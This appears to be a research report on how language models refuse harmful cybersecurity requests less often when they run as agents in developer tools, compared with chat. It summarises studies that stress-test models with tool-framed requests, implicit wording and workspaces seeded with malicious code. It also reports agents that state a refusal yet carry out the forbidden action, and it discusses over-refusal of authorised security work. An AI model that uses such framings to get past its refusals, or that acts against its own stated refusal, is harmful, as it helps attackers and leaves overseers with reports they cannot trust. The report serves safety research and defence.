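# Do agent and developer tool settings weaken AI models' refusals? Evidence and safeguards in cybersecurity

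## What changes when a language model works inside a developer tool?

Companies train language models to decline some requests, such as requests to steal passwords or write malicious software. Most people who have seen such a refusal saw it in a chat window. Programmers now also run the same models inside code editors and command-line tools, where the models can open files, change code and execute commands on a real machine. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work on their own for hours or even days. Refusal training has to work in both settings, and this matters most in computer security, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing.

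### The software around the model

On its own, a model can only return text. A developer makes it an agent by running it in a loop, in which the model plans, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the task ends. The software that runs the loop is called a scaffold, though many vendors call it a harness. For example, Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

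David and Gervais (2026) describe a simple agent in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. A Python program sends the task to the model, which replies with a structured request for an action. If the rules permit the action, the program executes it and returns the output to the model as text. This repeats until the model submits its final result or the budget runs out.

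Commercial scaffolds add more around the same core. They send a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of every request. Claude Code's system prompt covers tool use, safe behaviour and the format of replies. Scaffolds also supply tools for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. They give the agent a workspace of files and folders that it can read and change, and they apply permissions that determine what it may do without asking. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that an agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

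By the end of such a run, the programmer's one sentence is a small part of what the model has read. The rest is source code, command output and text the scaffold inserted, including project instructions a colleague may have written months earlier. In a long session, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit early instructions. All of this is part of a request's framing, meaning the setting and wording in which the request reaches the model, as distinct from what it would accomplish.

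The intent a user states can change whether a model refuses a request. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the security research company Irregular, presents two prompts with identical requested actions but different stated intents. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other. A single pair of prompts is enough to show that the effect exists, but not how common it is.

There is also no standard "agent setting" to compare with chat. Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents in *Inside the Scaffold* and found from 0 to 37 tools, seven strategies for shortening a long context, and control schemes ranging from a fixed sequence of steps to a search over many possible attempts. The same model therefore receives quite different text in different scaffolds, and a refusal rate measured in one may not apply to another.

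### From chat window to terminal

In a plain chat window, the model may write a script or explain a method, but the user has to copy it, run it and work out what went wrong if it fails.

Code editor assistants vary widely in what they can do. Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* describes suggestions that work on the open file as a programmer types, inline chat that works on selected code or the active terminal, and a chat panel that runs an agent over the whole workspace. Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft editor, has an "ask" mode and an "agent" mode. Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode* explains that ask mode stops after one response, while agent mode keeps editing code, running commands and checking the results until it reaches the goal or needs more input. Knowing only that someone used "an assistant in the editor" therefore reveals very little about what the model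 could do.

A terminal agent works from the command line, where programmers and administrators do much of their work. Claude Code can read the project and its recent change history, and it can run any command its user could. It also works through a desktop app, editor extensions and Slack, all using the same underlying loop. The interface therefore matters less than whether the model can act and how much surrounding material it reads.

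### Four layers of protection

In trained refusal, the model itself writes a reply declining the request, based on the request and everything else in its context. Because the refusal depends on how the model interprets that context, a change of framing can directly affect whether the model refuses.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model or detector that screens traffic and can block it, regardless of whether the main model would refuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Users can often tell a block from a refusal, which is a reply in the model's own words. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reproduces a block notice from Claude Code, which is an error message from the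 service with a link for requesting an adjustment.

Execution limits apply to commands, even when the model does not refuse to run them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two such limits for Codex, the company's coding agent. The operating system enforces a sandbox, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, the agent has no network access and can write only inside the workspace. But the user can loosen these limits, and one setting removes both. OpenAI presents its controls as protection for the user's code and data and also as a way to reduce misuse. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because a user who means harm will approve the action. Execution limits restrain such a user mainly when someone else controls the settings, such as an employer whose organization-wide configuration staff cannot override. Consistent with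 this, Anthropic's list of safeguards against cyber misuse of Fable 5 includes classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, but no sandbox.

In account monitoring, the provider searches stored traffic across many requests for patterns of misuse, usually after the event, and can withdraw access. Reviewers can learn much more from seeing the same odd request made against hundreds of unrelated companies than from seeing it once. Monitoring depends on stored traffic, which is why Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for security professionals after an identity check, generally requires participants to let the company retain their data.

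A developer setting may weaken a model's trained refusals without changing the product's classifiers, sandbox or monitoring. An experiment that counts only the model's own refusals therefore tests one layer of protection and does not measure the risk of the finished product. Similarly, when a product blocks a request, researchers cannot infer from the block alone whether the model would have refused.

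### One request in three settings

Suppose a user wants a list of the open services on a server, meaning the programs on it that accept connections from other computers, such as a website, a mail system or a remote login. Making the list changes nothing on the server, and administrators do it routinely. NIST, the US standards institute, tells organizations in its guide to security testing to identify the services on their networks, partly to make sure that machines run only approved ones. NIST adds that the results can help testers choose targets for a penetration test, in which hired experts attack a system with its owner's consent.

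Intruders choose targets from the same list. *Network Service Discovery* (2017), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists dozens of hacking groups and malicious programs that scan for services, and describes one campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to scan inside their victims' networks. Requests to list public services are therefore dual use, meaning that fulfilling them can help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic classifies them as "low-risk dual use" for Fable 5. It expects to allow requests in this category in many cases, but its classifiers still block a large fraction of them as a safety margin.

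In a chat window, a language model has little to go on besides the user's words. If a user asks how to list the services running on a server, the model can explain the method, as textbooks do, but the user must run the scan. The model cannot determine who owns the server or what the user will do with the results. Wrongly answering or refusing does little harm, because an attacker gains almost nothing from the explanation and an honest administrator can find it elsewhere.

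A terminal agent can run the scan itself if its network settings allow it, then read the results and go straight on to the next step. This can affect somebody's machine or network, and NIST notes that scanning can slow a network and set off intrusion alarms. The agent also has more evidence about the request. If the workspace contains the server's configuration files and a year of maintenance history, the user probably runs that server. If the address appears nowhere in the project, the agent has some reason to ask about it. But the user controls the workspace and could have copied every file in it, so the files can make an innocent explanation more likely but can't confirm it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out Anthropic's aims for its models, counts limited knowledge of the deployment context among the causes of unsafe behaviour. A model in a terminal can have this problem even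 after reading many files, because it may still not know whether the user runs the server.

A written penetration-test contract supplies that fact, at least to people. Such tests run under rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before the test starts. The testing firm Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* authorizes "low-volume port scanning and service enumeration", which describes our request in professional terms. If the user places the contract in the workspace, the agent can read it and check whether the server is in scope and whether the permitted dates have passed. It cannot establish from the text alone that the signature is genuine, that the client owns the server, or that the user is the tester named in the contract.

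Even the organization under test may struggle to tell a hired tester from an intruder by actions alone. NIST advises testers to log their activities partly so that the organization can distinguish the two afterwards. OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse includes dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization or beyond the authorization granted. A command does not show whether the user has permission, so somebody outside the conversation has to check. For its offensive-testing tier, Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that a person with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This check still relies on the applicant's word, but Anthropic has identified the organization that is applying.

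David and Gervais argue that declining to give details close to an attack is often right in ordinary chat. In an authorized workflow inside a sandbox, however, providing those details can be the task itself, and a refusal breaks legitimate defensive work. A lower refusal rate in agents is therefore not necessarily a fault, but it becomes one when the model also stops declining requests that no plausible authorization would cover.

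### Misuse and prompt injection

In all these cases, the user is the one whose intentions are in doubt. The subject here is misuse, in which a person asks the agent for something harmful and the safeguards are meant to protect others from that person.

In a prompt injection attack, a third party targets the user by hiding instructions in a file, web page or tool output that the agent reads while working. For example, an agent might open a project's documentation to answer a simple question, find a hidden instruction to scan the office network, and follow it. Approval prompts and sandboxes work well against prompt injection, since an honest user has good reason to reject a scan they didn't request. They do much less against misuse by the user, for the reason given above. Researchers report an "attack success rate" for both kinds of attack, so readers need to know who the attacker was to interpret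 the figure.

### Four rates, and two ways to read a change

Tests of misuse usually need both harmful and permitted requests, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe if tested only on harmful ones. A hypothetical test might give the same model 100 requests of each kind, once in chat and once in a terminal agent, with no classifier between the user and the model.

In this report, the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model agrees to carry out, whether or not the result works. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that lead to output judged harmful. Over-refusal means declining or blocking requests that the rules permit.

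| Invented results | Chat | Terminal agent | Change in points | Ratio, agent to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, harmful set | 95% | 90% | −5 | 0.95 |
| Compliance rate, harmful set | 5% | 10% | +5 | 2.0 |
| Attack success rate, harmful set | 4% | 6% | +2 | 1.5 |
| Over-refusal, permitted set | 8% | 4% | −4 | 0.5 |

The compliance rate and the attack success rate differ because a model can agree to a request and still fail to carry it out. In the terminal, the model agreed to ten harmful requests and produced harmful output for six. The gap can be wide in real tests. David and Gervais recorded no refusals from Google's Gemma 4 31B on authorized security tasks, yet the official version completed only 0.7% of them.

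The top two rows of the table describe the same change. A vendor could correctly report that refusals fell from 95% to 90%, which sounds minor, and a critic could correctly report that compliance with harmful requests doubled. The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. Had refusals fallen from 50% to 45%, also a five-point drop, compliance would have risen by only a tenth, from 50% to 55%. The percentage-point change gives the extra volume, which in both cases is 500 more harmful requests accepted in every 10,000. The ratio measures how much of the earlier protection has gone, and is more informative for a model that used to refuse nearly everything. However, it is less reliable here because it compares only five requests with ten, a difference that chance alone could produce.

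Over-refusal also fell in the invented test, from eight permitted requests to four. In the terminal, the model accepted more of both the harmful and the permitted requests, which suggests that it became more likely to comply with any request. If it had used the extra context to tell the two sets apart, it would have refused fewer permitted requests while still refusing the harmful ones.

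## Does the same model refuse less when it works as an agent?

When researchers give one model the same harmful requests in chat and as an agent, the model nearly always refuses fewer of them as an agent, though in a few results it refuses more. The size of the drop is much less certain, ranging from about two percentage points to more than eighty depending on the model and the test.

Part of that spread arises because it is hard to change only the setting. A user might ask a chatbot to write a threatening email but would ask an agent to write and send it, so the two requests cannot have identical wording. Scoring also changes, because a researcher can judge a chatbot by reading its reply but has to work out what an agent did.

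### The 2024 comparisons

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) presents BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. The team first tested eight models on these tasks and on chat requests with the same aims, without trying to trick them. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% of the tasks as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 were among the models whose rates changed least, but both still rose about fivefold, from 2% each in chat to 11% and 10% as agents.

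The browser tasks contained details that the chat requests lacked, such as an address to send a message to, which may account for some of the rise. OpenAI's o1 models, the two Claude models and Llama 3.1 still refused most tasks that involved writing harmful content. They mainly failed to refuse tasks where the harm came from a series of actions that were each fairly innocent alone, such as repeated attempts to log in to someone else's account.

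AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues released in the same month, gives an agent harmful tasks and the tools to complete them. It scores whether the model refuses and, separately, how much of the harmful task it completes. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out that one run can count as a refusal and still score for partial completion, because some agents refused only after they had used several tools.

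A year later, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reported a similar contrast for agents that control a whole computer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out 90% of the malicious tasks, five percentage points more than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newer model may have been better at completing tasks, so the increase alone does not show that it refused less.

### Requests phrased as tool operations

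Later experiments matched the requests more closely. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses 1,040 pairs of prompts across 13 categories of harm. Both prompts in a pair have the same harmful aim, but one states it directly and the other expresses it as operations for the model's tools. All three models in the experiment refused the tool version less often:

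- GPT-OSS-20b fell from 85.2% to 45.0%.
- DeepSeek-Chat fell from 76.9% to 46.3%.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.7% to 69.9%.

If every request that a model did not refuse counts as compliance, GPT-OSS-20b complied with 15% of the direct requests and 55% of the tool versions, nearly four times as many. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 19% to 30%, an increase of about half. With so many pairs, each of the three drops in refusal rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

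Compliance with fraud and discrimination requests was above 50%, while refusals of hate speech stayed high. This fits the BrowserART results, since hate speech is offensive however a user asks for it, but a fraudulent payment can look like any other payment. Many security requests are probably more like fraud, since a server scan looks the same with or without permission.

The pairs differ in wording as well as in their mention of tools, so either could explain the drop in refusals. A separate judge model rated at least 98.9% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but requests with the same meaning can still differ in how alarming they sound.

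Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided much of this problem by keeping AgentHarm's harmful requests the same and changing only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in four steps. They began with plain chat, then added a system prompt that encouraged tool use without giving the model any tools. Next they showed the model the relevant tools but told it to answer in ordinary prose. Finally they told it to use the tools.

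| Refusal rate on AgentHarm requests | Plain chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose answer requested | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
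| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

A prompt describing the model as an agent had no consistent effect, though refusals rose slightly in six of the eight models. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in every model, by 6 to 39 points, even though the instructions still asked for prose. Telling the model to act lowered them further.

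Refusal rates in chat were also a poor guide to refusal rates with tools. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost the same share of requests in chat, 94.1% and 93.5%. When told to use the tools, Llama refused fewer than one in ten requests, while Gemma refused more than three in four.

The team had to score the chat and tool conditions differently. It used a judge model to assess the chat replies, but in the tool conditions it checked whether the tested model had called the relevant function. This difference could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. The wording of the added instructions could also matter, though the team tried three versions of each and averaged the results. All eight models were fairly small, and the team switched off extended reasoning where it could.

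GPT-OSS-20b, the only model in both experiments, lost 40 points in the tool-framing study and 20 points here. Both figures depend on the requests and instructions in each test as well as on the model.

### Coding agents and malicious software

JAWS-Bench is the experiment closest to everyday developer tools. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) built it for *Breaking the Code* to test whether coding agents will write malicious software such as spyware and worms. They ran seven models inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for up to 100 steps per request, with nobody present to approve actions or answer questions. The newest models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, date from spring 2025.

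JAWS-Bench has three kinds of workspace. In the empty workspace, the agent gets one of 182 written requests and must write the program from scratch. In the single-file workspace, it gets one of 100 partly written malicious programs to complete. In the multi-file workspace, it gets one of 180 larger projects with malicious code spread over several files and one function missing.

The team scored each run on four cumulative measures: compliance, attack success, harmful results whose code had no syntax errors, and harmful results whose code also ran from start to finish. Each is a share of all requests, so the figures cannot rise from one stage to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged compliance and harm. When the researchers checked 100 outputs by hand, they disagreed with it on three, and in each of those either they or the model had answered "unclear".

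#### With and without the agent

To isolate the effect of the agent, Saha and colleagues also sent requests directly to the seven models. This comparison covers only explicit requests, which openly state their malicious purpose, in the empty workspace.

| Attack success rate, explicit requests | Model alone | Same model in OpenHands | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% | −19.1 | 0.44 |
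| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% | +8.8 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% | +20.3 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% | +15.0 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% | +25.2 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.75% | 60.00% | +6.3 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.00% | 72.50% | +37.5 | 2.07 |
| Mean of the column | 31.4% | 44.8% | +13.4 | 1.58 |

Saha and colleagues report that putting a model in an agent multiplies its attack success rate by 1.6 on average. This figure is the mean of seven ratios, and Qwen3-235B has a large influence on it because that model started from a low base, even though DeepSeek-R1 gained more percentage points. Averaging the attack success rates first gives a rise from 31.4% to 44.8%, or a factor of 1.4. Both calculations are correct, but the 13-point rise better shows how much more harmful code the agents produced.

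Some of the individual changes are small enough that chance could explain them. The agent percentages are based on 80 explicit requests, so the rise for o1 amounts to seven additional successes and the rise for Llama 3.1 70B to five. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Llama 3 8B's 30 additional successes.

GPT-4.1 was probably about as willing to comply when it worked as an agent, although it looked safer when judged by its final files. Much of that apparent improvement came from the experiment's set-up. In many runs, the agent asked the user for clarification, got no answer because the experiment was fully automatic, and often left the workspace unchanged. A real user could have answered and carried on. When the researchers judged the whole run instead of the final files, they found that GPT-4.1 had complied in about 35% of cases, close to its 34% attack success rate without the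 agent.

The wording of the request had a larger effect than the agent. JAWS-Bench also contains implicit requests, which describe a malicious aim without the words that usually reveal it. Across the seven agents, mean attack success was 45% on explicit requests and 76% on implicit ones, a 31-point gap that is more than twice the average effect of adding the agent. There is no comparison with the bare models for implicit requests, so the agent's effect on those is unknown.

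#### What the workspace changed

Compliance was higher when the workspace already contained malicious code. The published average for the empty workspace includes Llama 3 8B, but the other two averages do not, so the table below uses only the six models with results in all three workspaces.

| Mean of six models | Empty | Single file | Multiple files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complied | 56.2% | 77.7% | 84.0% |
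| and the result was harmful | 54.3% | 71.2% | 74.1% |
| and the code had no syntax errors | 49.6% | 26.0% | 59.8% |
| and the program ran to the end | 28.1% | 4.3% | 31.3% |

GPT-4.1 changed most. It complied with 33% of the requests in the empty workspace, 98% in the single-file workspace and 97% in the multi-file workspace. Compliance by o1 rose from 24% to 60% and 65%. Both models had been relatively cautious when given only a written request. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B complied with about three quarters of the written requests, but with 57% and 56% in the single-file workspace. Saha and colleagues attribute dips of this kind to trouble with the editing task, not to greater caution.

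The task changed from writing a new program to completing an existing one, so these figures do not isolate the effect of having files in the workspace. An attacker who supplies most of a malicious program needs less from the agent. The judge also saw the finished files, including harmful code that was there before the agent began. The results do show that a model's refusal rate on written requests can be a poor predictor of its behaviour once the user supplies code. GPT-4.1 refused two thirds of the written requests and almost none of those that came with code.

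Compliance also did not reliably produce working malware. In the single-file workspace, the agents complied with 78% of requests, but only 4% of requests led to a harmful program that ran to the end. In about half of those runs, the agent failed at least once to make the edit it intended, and in about 11% it never succeeded. The agents complied at a similar rate in the larger projects, which gave them more existing code to work with, but 31% of requests there led to a harmful program that ran. Measuring only compliance would therefore have missed most of the difference in danger between the two seeded workspaces.

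#### Other scaffolds

Saha and colleagues repeated the empty-workspace test in SWE-Agent, another open-source coding agent, and in OpenAI's Codex. They planned to use GPT-4.1 throughout, but it was no longer available in Codex, so they used GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini there. Because the Codex test changed both the scaffold and the model, its results cannot show the effect of either alone.

SWE-Agent and OpenHands ran the same model, and their overall attack success rates were almost identical, at 31% and 32%. But SWE-Agent had the higher rate on explicit requests, 29% against 15%, while OpenHands had the higher rate on implicit requests, 49% against 33%. Changing the scaffold can evidently change which requests succeed, even when the overall rate barely changes.

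### When a refusal does not stop the action

In a chat window, a refusal normally ends the matter until the user tries again, but an agent keeps running. Saha and colleagues found runs in the JAWS-Bench logs in which the model refused at first and later produced the malicious program. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues had already seen browser agents write that they could not help and then carry out the task anyway. A researcher who recorded only the first reply would have counted these runs as refusals.

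Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for work in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and then asked them to misuse those tools. Every model had some runs in which it attempted a forbidden action and then refused the request in its final reply. The researchers found 219 such runs even when the system prompt told the model to check authorization before each action. The study did not compare chat with an agent, but its results suggest that such comparisons should check a model's actions as well as its final reply when counting refusals.

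In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with tools act on harmful requests that they refuse in chat. They wrote matching versions of each request for chat and for a model with tools, and tested five open-weight models on 384 sets. Of the requests a model refused in chat, the share that led to a forbidden action once it had tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B.

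This measure can detect only deterioration, because it leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat but did not act on when it had tools. There may have been many of these. Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse 37% of the harmful requests in chat but took a forbidden action on only 17% of them with tools. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 25% and 54%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because failing to refuse in chat is not the same as taking a forbidden action. Even so, a model whose chat refusals often fail to carry over to tool use does not necessarily do more harm overall.

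Command R 7B's low score of 10% can also mislead. The model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but it broke a rule every time it did. It also tended not to use tools for permitted requests, so its score may reflect that tendency more than any judgement about harm.

A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) told two older models not to transfer more than $1,000 at a time. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the limit. With a transfer tool, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request. The users in this test had no harmful purpose, so the result is more about following rules than refusing misuse.

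### Tests on models from 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by late-2026 standards. The matched tests on newer commercial models differ widely on the size of the drop in refusals.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) report the smallest drops in refusals, in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave eleven models harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools for examining the picture, such as a zoom function and a program that reads text. Every model refused less often with the tools on all three benchmarks. The share of harmful questions that the model failed to refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The increase was larger for some open-weight models, such as GLM-5V-Turbo, where the share rose from 38.7% to 51.3%.

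The paper's abstract gives a much larger figure, a relative increase of up to 68.7%, which comes from GLM-5V-Turbo on one of the three benchmarks, where failures rose from 24.9% to 42.0%. The average relative increase was 17.7%. Still, the small effects in the commercial models seem real. Takehi and colleagues varied the style of the instructions separately from the tools in five of these models. The tools added about four percentage points to the failure rate, while the style changed it by half a point at most.

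These tools only helped the model see. They could not send messages or change anything outside the test, and the model's final answer was still text. A terminal agent can do far more, so the drop of two to five points cannot be used as an estimate for terminal agents.

Robots are at the other extreme. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a pressurized can on a burner. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of requests. When the models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25%, depending on the method of control. Tests on a physical robot gave similar results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

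When Sun and colleagues also told the models in text that they were controlling a robot and asked for a plan, refusals rose to 84%. As in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, describing the model as an agent did not reduce refusals, which fell only when it had the means to act.

One task, which effectively asked the robot to stab a baby doll, went against the trend. In text, the two Claude models each accepted all ten requests. On the physical robot, they were among four models that together refused in 70 of 78 trials, often because the doll they saw might have been a real infant, a reason for caution that the text had not given them.

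In other trials, relying on the camera made the models less safe because they did not recognize an object or did not connect it with the danger. This explains some of the drop in refusals, but probably not most of it, because refusals during robot control stayed at 18% even when the researchers listed the objects by name. The exact percentages are not very reliable, since there were only five tasks with one wording each. They are also weak evidence about security requests, where the model can usually read what the user wants without a camera.

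In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (November 2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra control a robot arm by writing and running code in Codex, a developer tool. No model refused any of the 36 tasks. Between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its reasoning effort.

Those totals cover more than misuse. Judging from the published percentages, a user deliberately asked for harm in only about eight of the tasks, several of which involved drawing or writing offensive material. In the rest, an innocent request was dangerous in the circumstances, or the task tested prompt injection. GPT-6 Astra completed the deliberately harmful tasks in 50% of runs at low reasoning effort and 100% at high effort. It refused none at either setting, so the increase came from carrying out the tasks better. Sun and Zhang did not test the same requests in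 chat, so their results show that the models were very incautious in this setting, but not whether they were less cautious than in chat.

In an ordinary code editor, the newer models can be much stricter. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) put 204 harmful requests directly to four models in GitHub Copilot. Only 8 of the 816 attempts succeeded, although all 816 succeeded over a longer coding session. The editor alone can't have weakened the models' refusals much, since 99% of direct attempts failed.

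Current models can be just as strict about security requests. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), five of seven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request to demonstrate that a software flaw was exploitable or to write a working exploit. These included 157 requests for demonstrations that the benchmark classes as lower risk. A matched test of these models would start from a 100% refusal rate, so even a small drop in a terminal agent would be easy to see. None of the matched experiments described here has tested these models on such requests in both settings.

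## Why would a developer setting lower a model's caution?

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the drop in refusals. Several could be true at once, but each leads to a prediction that experiments could test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training used mostly chat examples | Refusals rise sharply once a model also learns from harmful agent tasks | The same number of extra chat examples works just as well |
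| Training for agent tasks erodes refusal | A model refuses less after that training than before it | Refusals hold steady, or any other harmless training does equal damage |
| Models treat writing code differently from explaining a topic | Requests for programs get fewer refusals even in plain chat | Refusals fall just as far in agents that write no code |
| Technical detail hides a harmful purpose | Refusals fall when a request leaves out its purpose, in chat as well as in agents | Refusals fall even when the purpose is plain |
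| Work over many steps crowds out judgement of the whole | Refusals start at their normal level and weaken as steps accumulate | Refusals fall before the model has taken any step |

### Safety training based on chat

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models refused AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for text, with how often they refused the harmful tool tasks in AgentHarm. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini refused roughly 90% or more of the AdvBench requests, but only 9% and 18% of the AgentHarm tasks, respectively. The two sets contain different requests, so the tools may not account for the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86% of the AgentHarm tasks, which shows that a model can still refuse most harmful tasks when it has tools.

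The team then trained three small models on about 18,700 examples of agent tasks, in which the correct response to a harmful task was a refusal. Refusal rates on AgentHarm rose from 0% to 79.5% in Ministral 8B, from 21.6% to 85.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 52.8% to 88.6% in Functionary Small. Refusal rates on harmless tasks rose by at most 12 percentage points. Simply instructing the models to refuse harmful requests had a much smaller effect and left Ministral's refusal rate below 1%.

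These results fit the idea that the original safety training lacked agent examples, but extra refusal training could also help if something else had weakened the refusals. A better test would also train a second group of models on the same number of extra refusals in chat form.

Some models seem to have learned caution but fail to apply it when they have tools. Gupta and colleagues added a safety reminder to the system prompt and measured how often requests that a model had refused in chat still led to a forbidden action with tools. The rate fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. A short reminder cannot teach a model what is harmful, so Gemma and Llama must already have learned most of what they needed to refuse.

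### Training for agent tasks

Developers also train models to be capable agents, usually on examples in which the model completes a harmless task. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects refusals. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless web or coding tasks, and two commercial models on coding tasks. They then tested them on harmful web tasks from their own benchmark, WebDojo, and on risky coding tasks from RedCode-Exec.

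| Before → after training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 20.6% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
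| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

After training, the models completed more harmful tasks in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 34 percentage points. Refusals fell in six comparisons, stayed level in one and rose in one, so some of the increase came from greater skill. GLM-4 refused 4% of the harmful web tasks both before and after training, yet its completion rate on them rose by 34 points.

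Llama 3.1 8B shows the clearest sign of lost caution. After training on code, it completed the same number of harmless tasks as before, but its refusal rate fell from 15% to 3% and its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 23 percentage points. However, the harmless and harmful tests used different tasks, so the model may have gained skills that only the harmful test measured.

Most of these models refused few harmful tasks even before the extra training, which then removed much of their remaining caution. The low initial refusal rates could be due to earlier tool training by the developers or a lack of agent examples in safety training.

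Hahm and colleagues also found that replies began differently after the extra training. Before it, every refusal Llama gave on WebDojo opened with "I cannot". In one example after training, the model gave a 99% probability to the symbol that opens an action. When the researchers forced its replies to open with "I can't", the trained model refused every harmful web task but only 11% of harmful coding tasks. They based a defence, Prefix Injection Guard, on this observation.

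Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, had more mixed effects. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen and Llama models to answer questions with a search tool. The training evidently did not weaken ordinary refusals. On a 100-point scale of how strongly a model refuses, Qwen scored 91.8 before training and 92.5 after, and Llama scored 96.2 before and 97.1 after.

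The loss appeared when the researchers induced a search before the model had begun to refuse. The trained models then tended to run a series of harmful searches, which scored up to about 69% lower on safety than the original models' searches. As training went on, the models answered more questions correctly, but their searches under this condition became less safe. As in the WebDojo result, safety depended largely on whether the reply began with a refusal or an action.

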